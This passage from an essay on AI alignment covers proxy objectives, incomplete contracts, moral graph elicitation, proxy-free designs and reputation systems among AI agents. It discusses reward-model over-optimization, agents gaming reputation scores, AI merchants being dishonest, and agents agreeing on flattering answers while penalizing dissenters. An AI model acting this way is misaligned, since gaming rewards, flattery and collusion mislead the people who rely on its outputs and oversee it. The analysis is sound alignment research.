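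Neth objects that the designers would need to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and then they would hardly need a proxy. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but less precise updates can still help. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, although each round helps less than the one before.

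People who write contracts face a similar problem. No contract covers everything that might happen, because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and drafting takes time. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbor's fence still knows not to knock it down, and a court would agree. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that AI objectives are incomplete for similar reasons, so AI developers could learn from law and economics.

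The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only part of a job can be measured, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, so a flat wage can be better than a bonus. This is another argument for limited pressure. But an employee on a flat wage is also guided by conscience, reputation and some fear of being sued. An AI system would have to learn the norms that govern the unmeasured parts of the job, and its developer would need some way to check that it had.

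### Richer descriptions of value

Many developers now write principles for their models in plain language. Edelman and colleagues think these principles are too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing or explaining the ideas. They want "thick models of value", which record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values.

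Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Some people who began with a religious instruction ended up describing considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph.

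In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people with opposed opinions can accept a common procedure, but it is not evidence that an AI trained on the graph would behave well, because turning the winning values into answers is a separate step.

Edelman and colleagues also propose intermediaries that would bargain with companies on behalf of many consumers and pay according to how much a product improves those consumers' lives, as judged by their own values. A social network would then earn little from compulsive scrolling. But its revenue would depend on a measure of flourishing, so the company would have an incentive to raise the measure without improving anyone's life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the measure must resist manipulation and that thick models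 are still mostly theoretical.

### Doing without proxies

Chang went further at a 2025 colloquium, arguing that a proxy that isn't itself a value can never stand in for one across a wide range of circumstances, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Chang's example is a hiring program that compares candidates' CVs with those of current employees, and so marks down people from other backgrounds. She wants AI that works directly with facts about value, in small specialized systems that each handle one kind of moral or practical problem.

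The theorems above support part of this, because fixed proxies tend to fail when conditions change or pressure grows. The alternative is harder to picture. The best candidate isn't already labelled as such, so engineers would have to train the system on someone's judgments or on some record of performance, which are also proxies. Keeping each system small would at least limit the range of circumstances in which its proxy has to work.

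Her second proposal seems more practical. When options are on a par, the system should recognize this and hand the choice back to a person. Chang argues that people create new reasons for an option by committing to it, so no machine could have found the answer in advance. She thinks her proposal requires fundamentally redesigning AI models, but a system that only flags close calls would already leave many of these choices to people. It would have to flag them sparingly, because someone who gets fifty such questions a day will soon start clicking on the first option.

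### Reputation among AI agents

*Rethinking AI Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that scores stop tracking what is true and right because of what it calls "feedback collapse", in which developers compress complex values into scores and then freeze them. It proposes training AI agents in a society of other agents that criticize one another, build reputations and punish bad behavior. Feedback would then keep changing with the agents' behavior, leaving no single fixed score for them to exploit.

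Reputation systems give this idea mixed support. Freelancers' ratings inflated, and Amazon sellers bought reviews. In Yang and colleagues' study, reputation penalties made AI merchants much more honest only when combined with a reminder. If reputation brings an agent more work or influence, the agent has a reason to game it.

AI agents may also be worse at catching one another's mistakes than people are. If nine reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 90 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 percent of the time when they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes. Agents from different developers would probably be more independent, but many learn from similar data and human ratings. A society of agents could therefore agree on a flattering answer and lower the reputation of any agent that objected.
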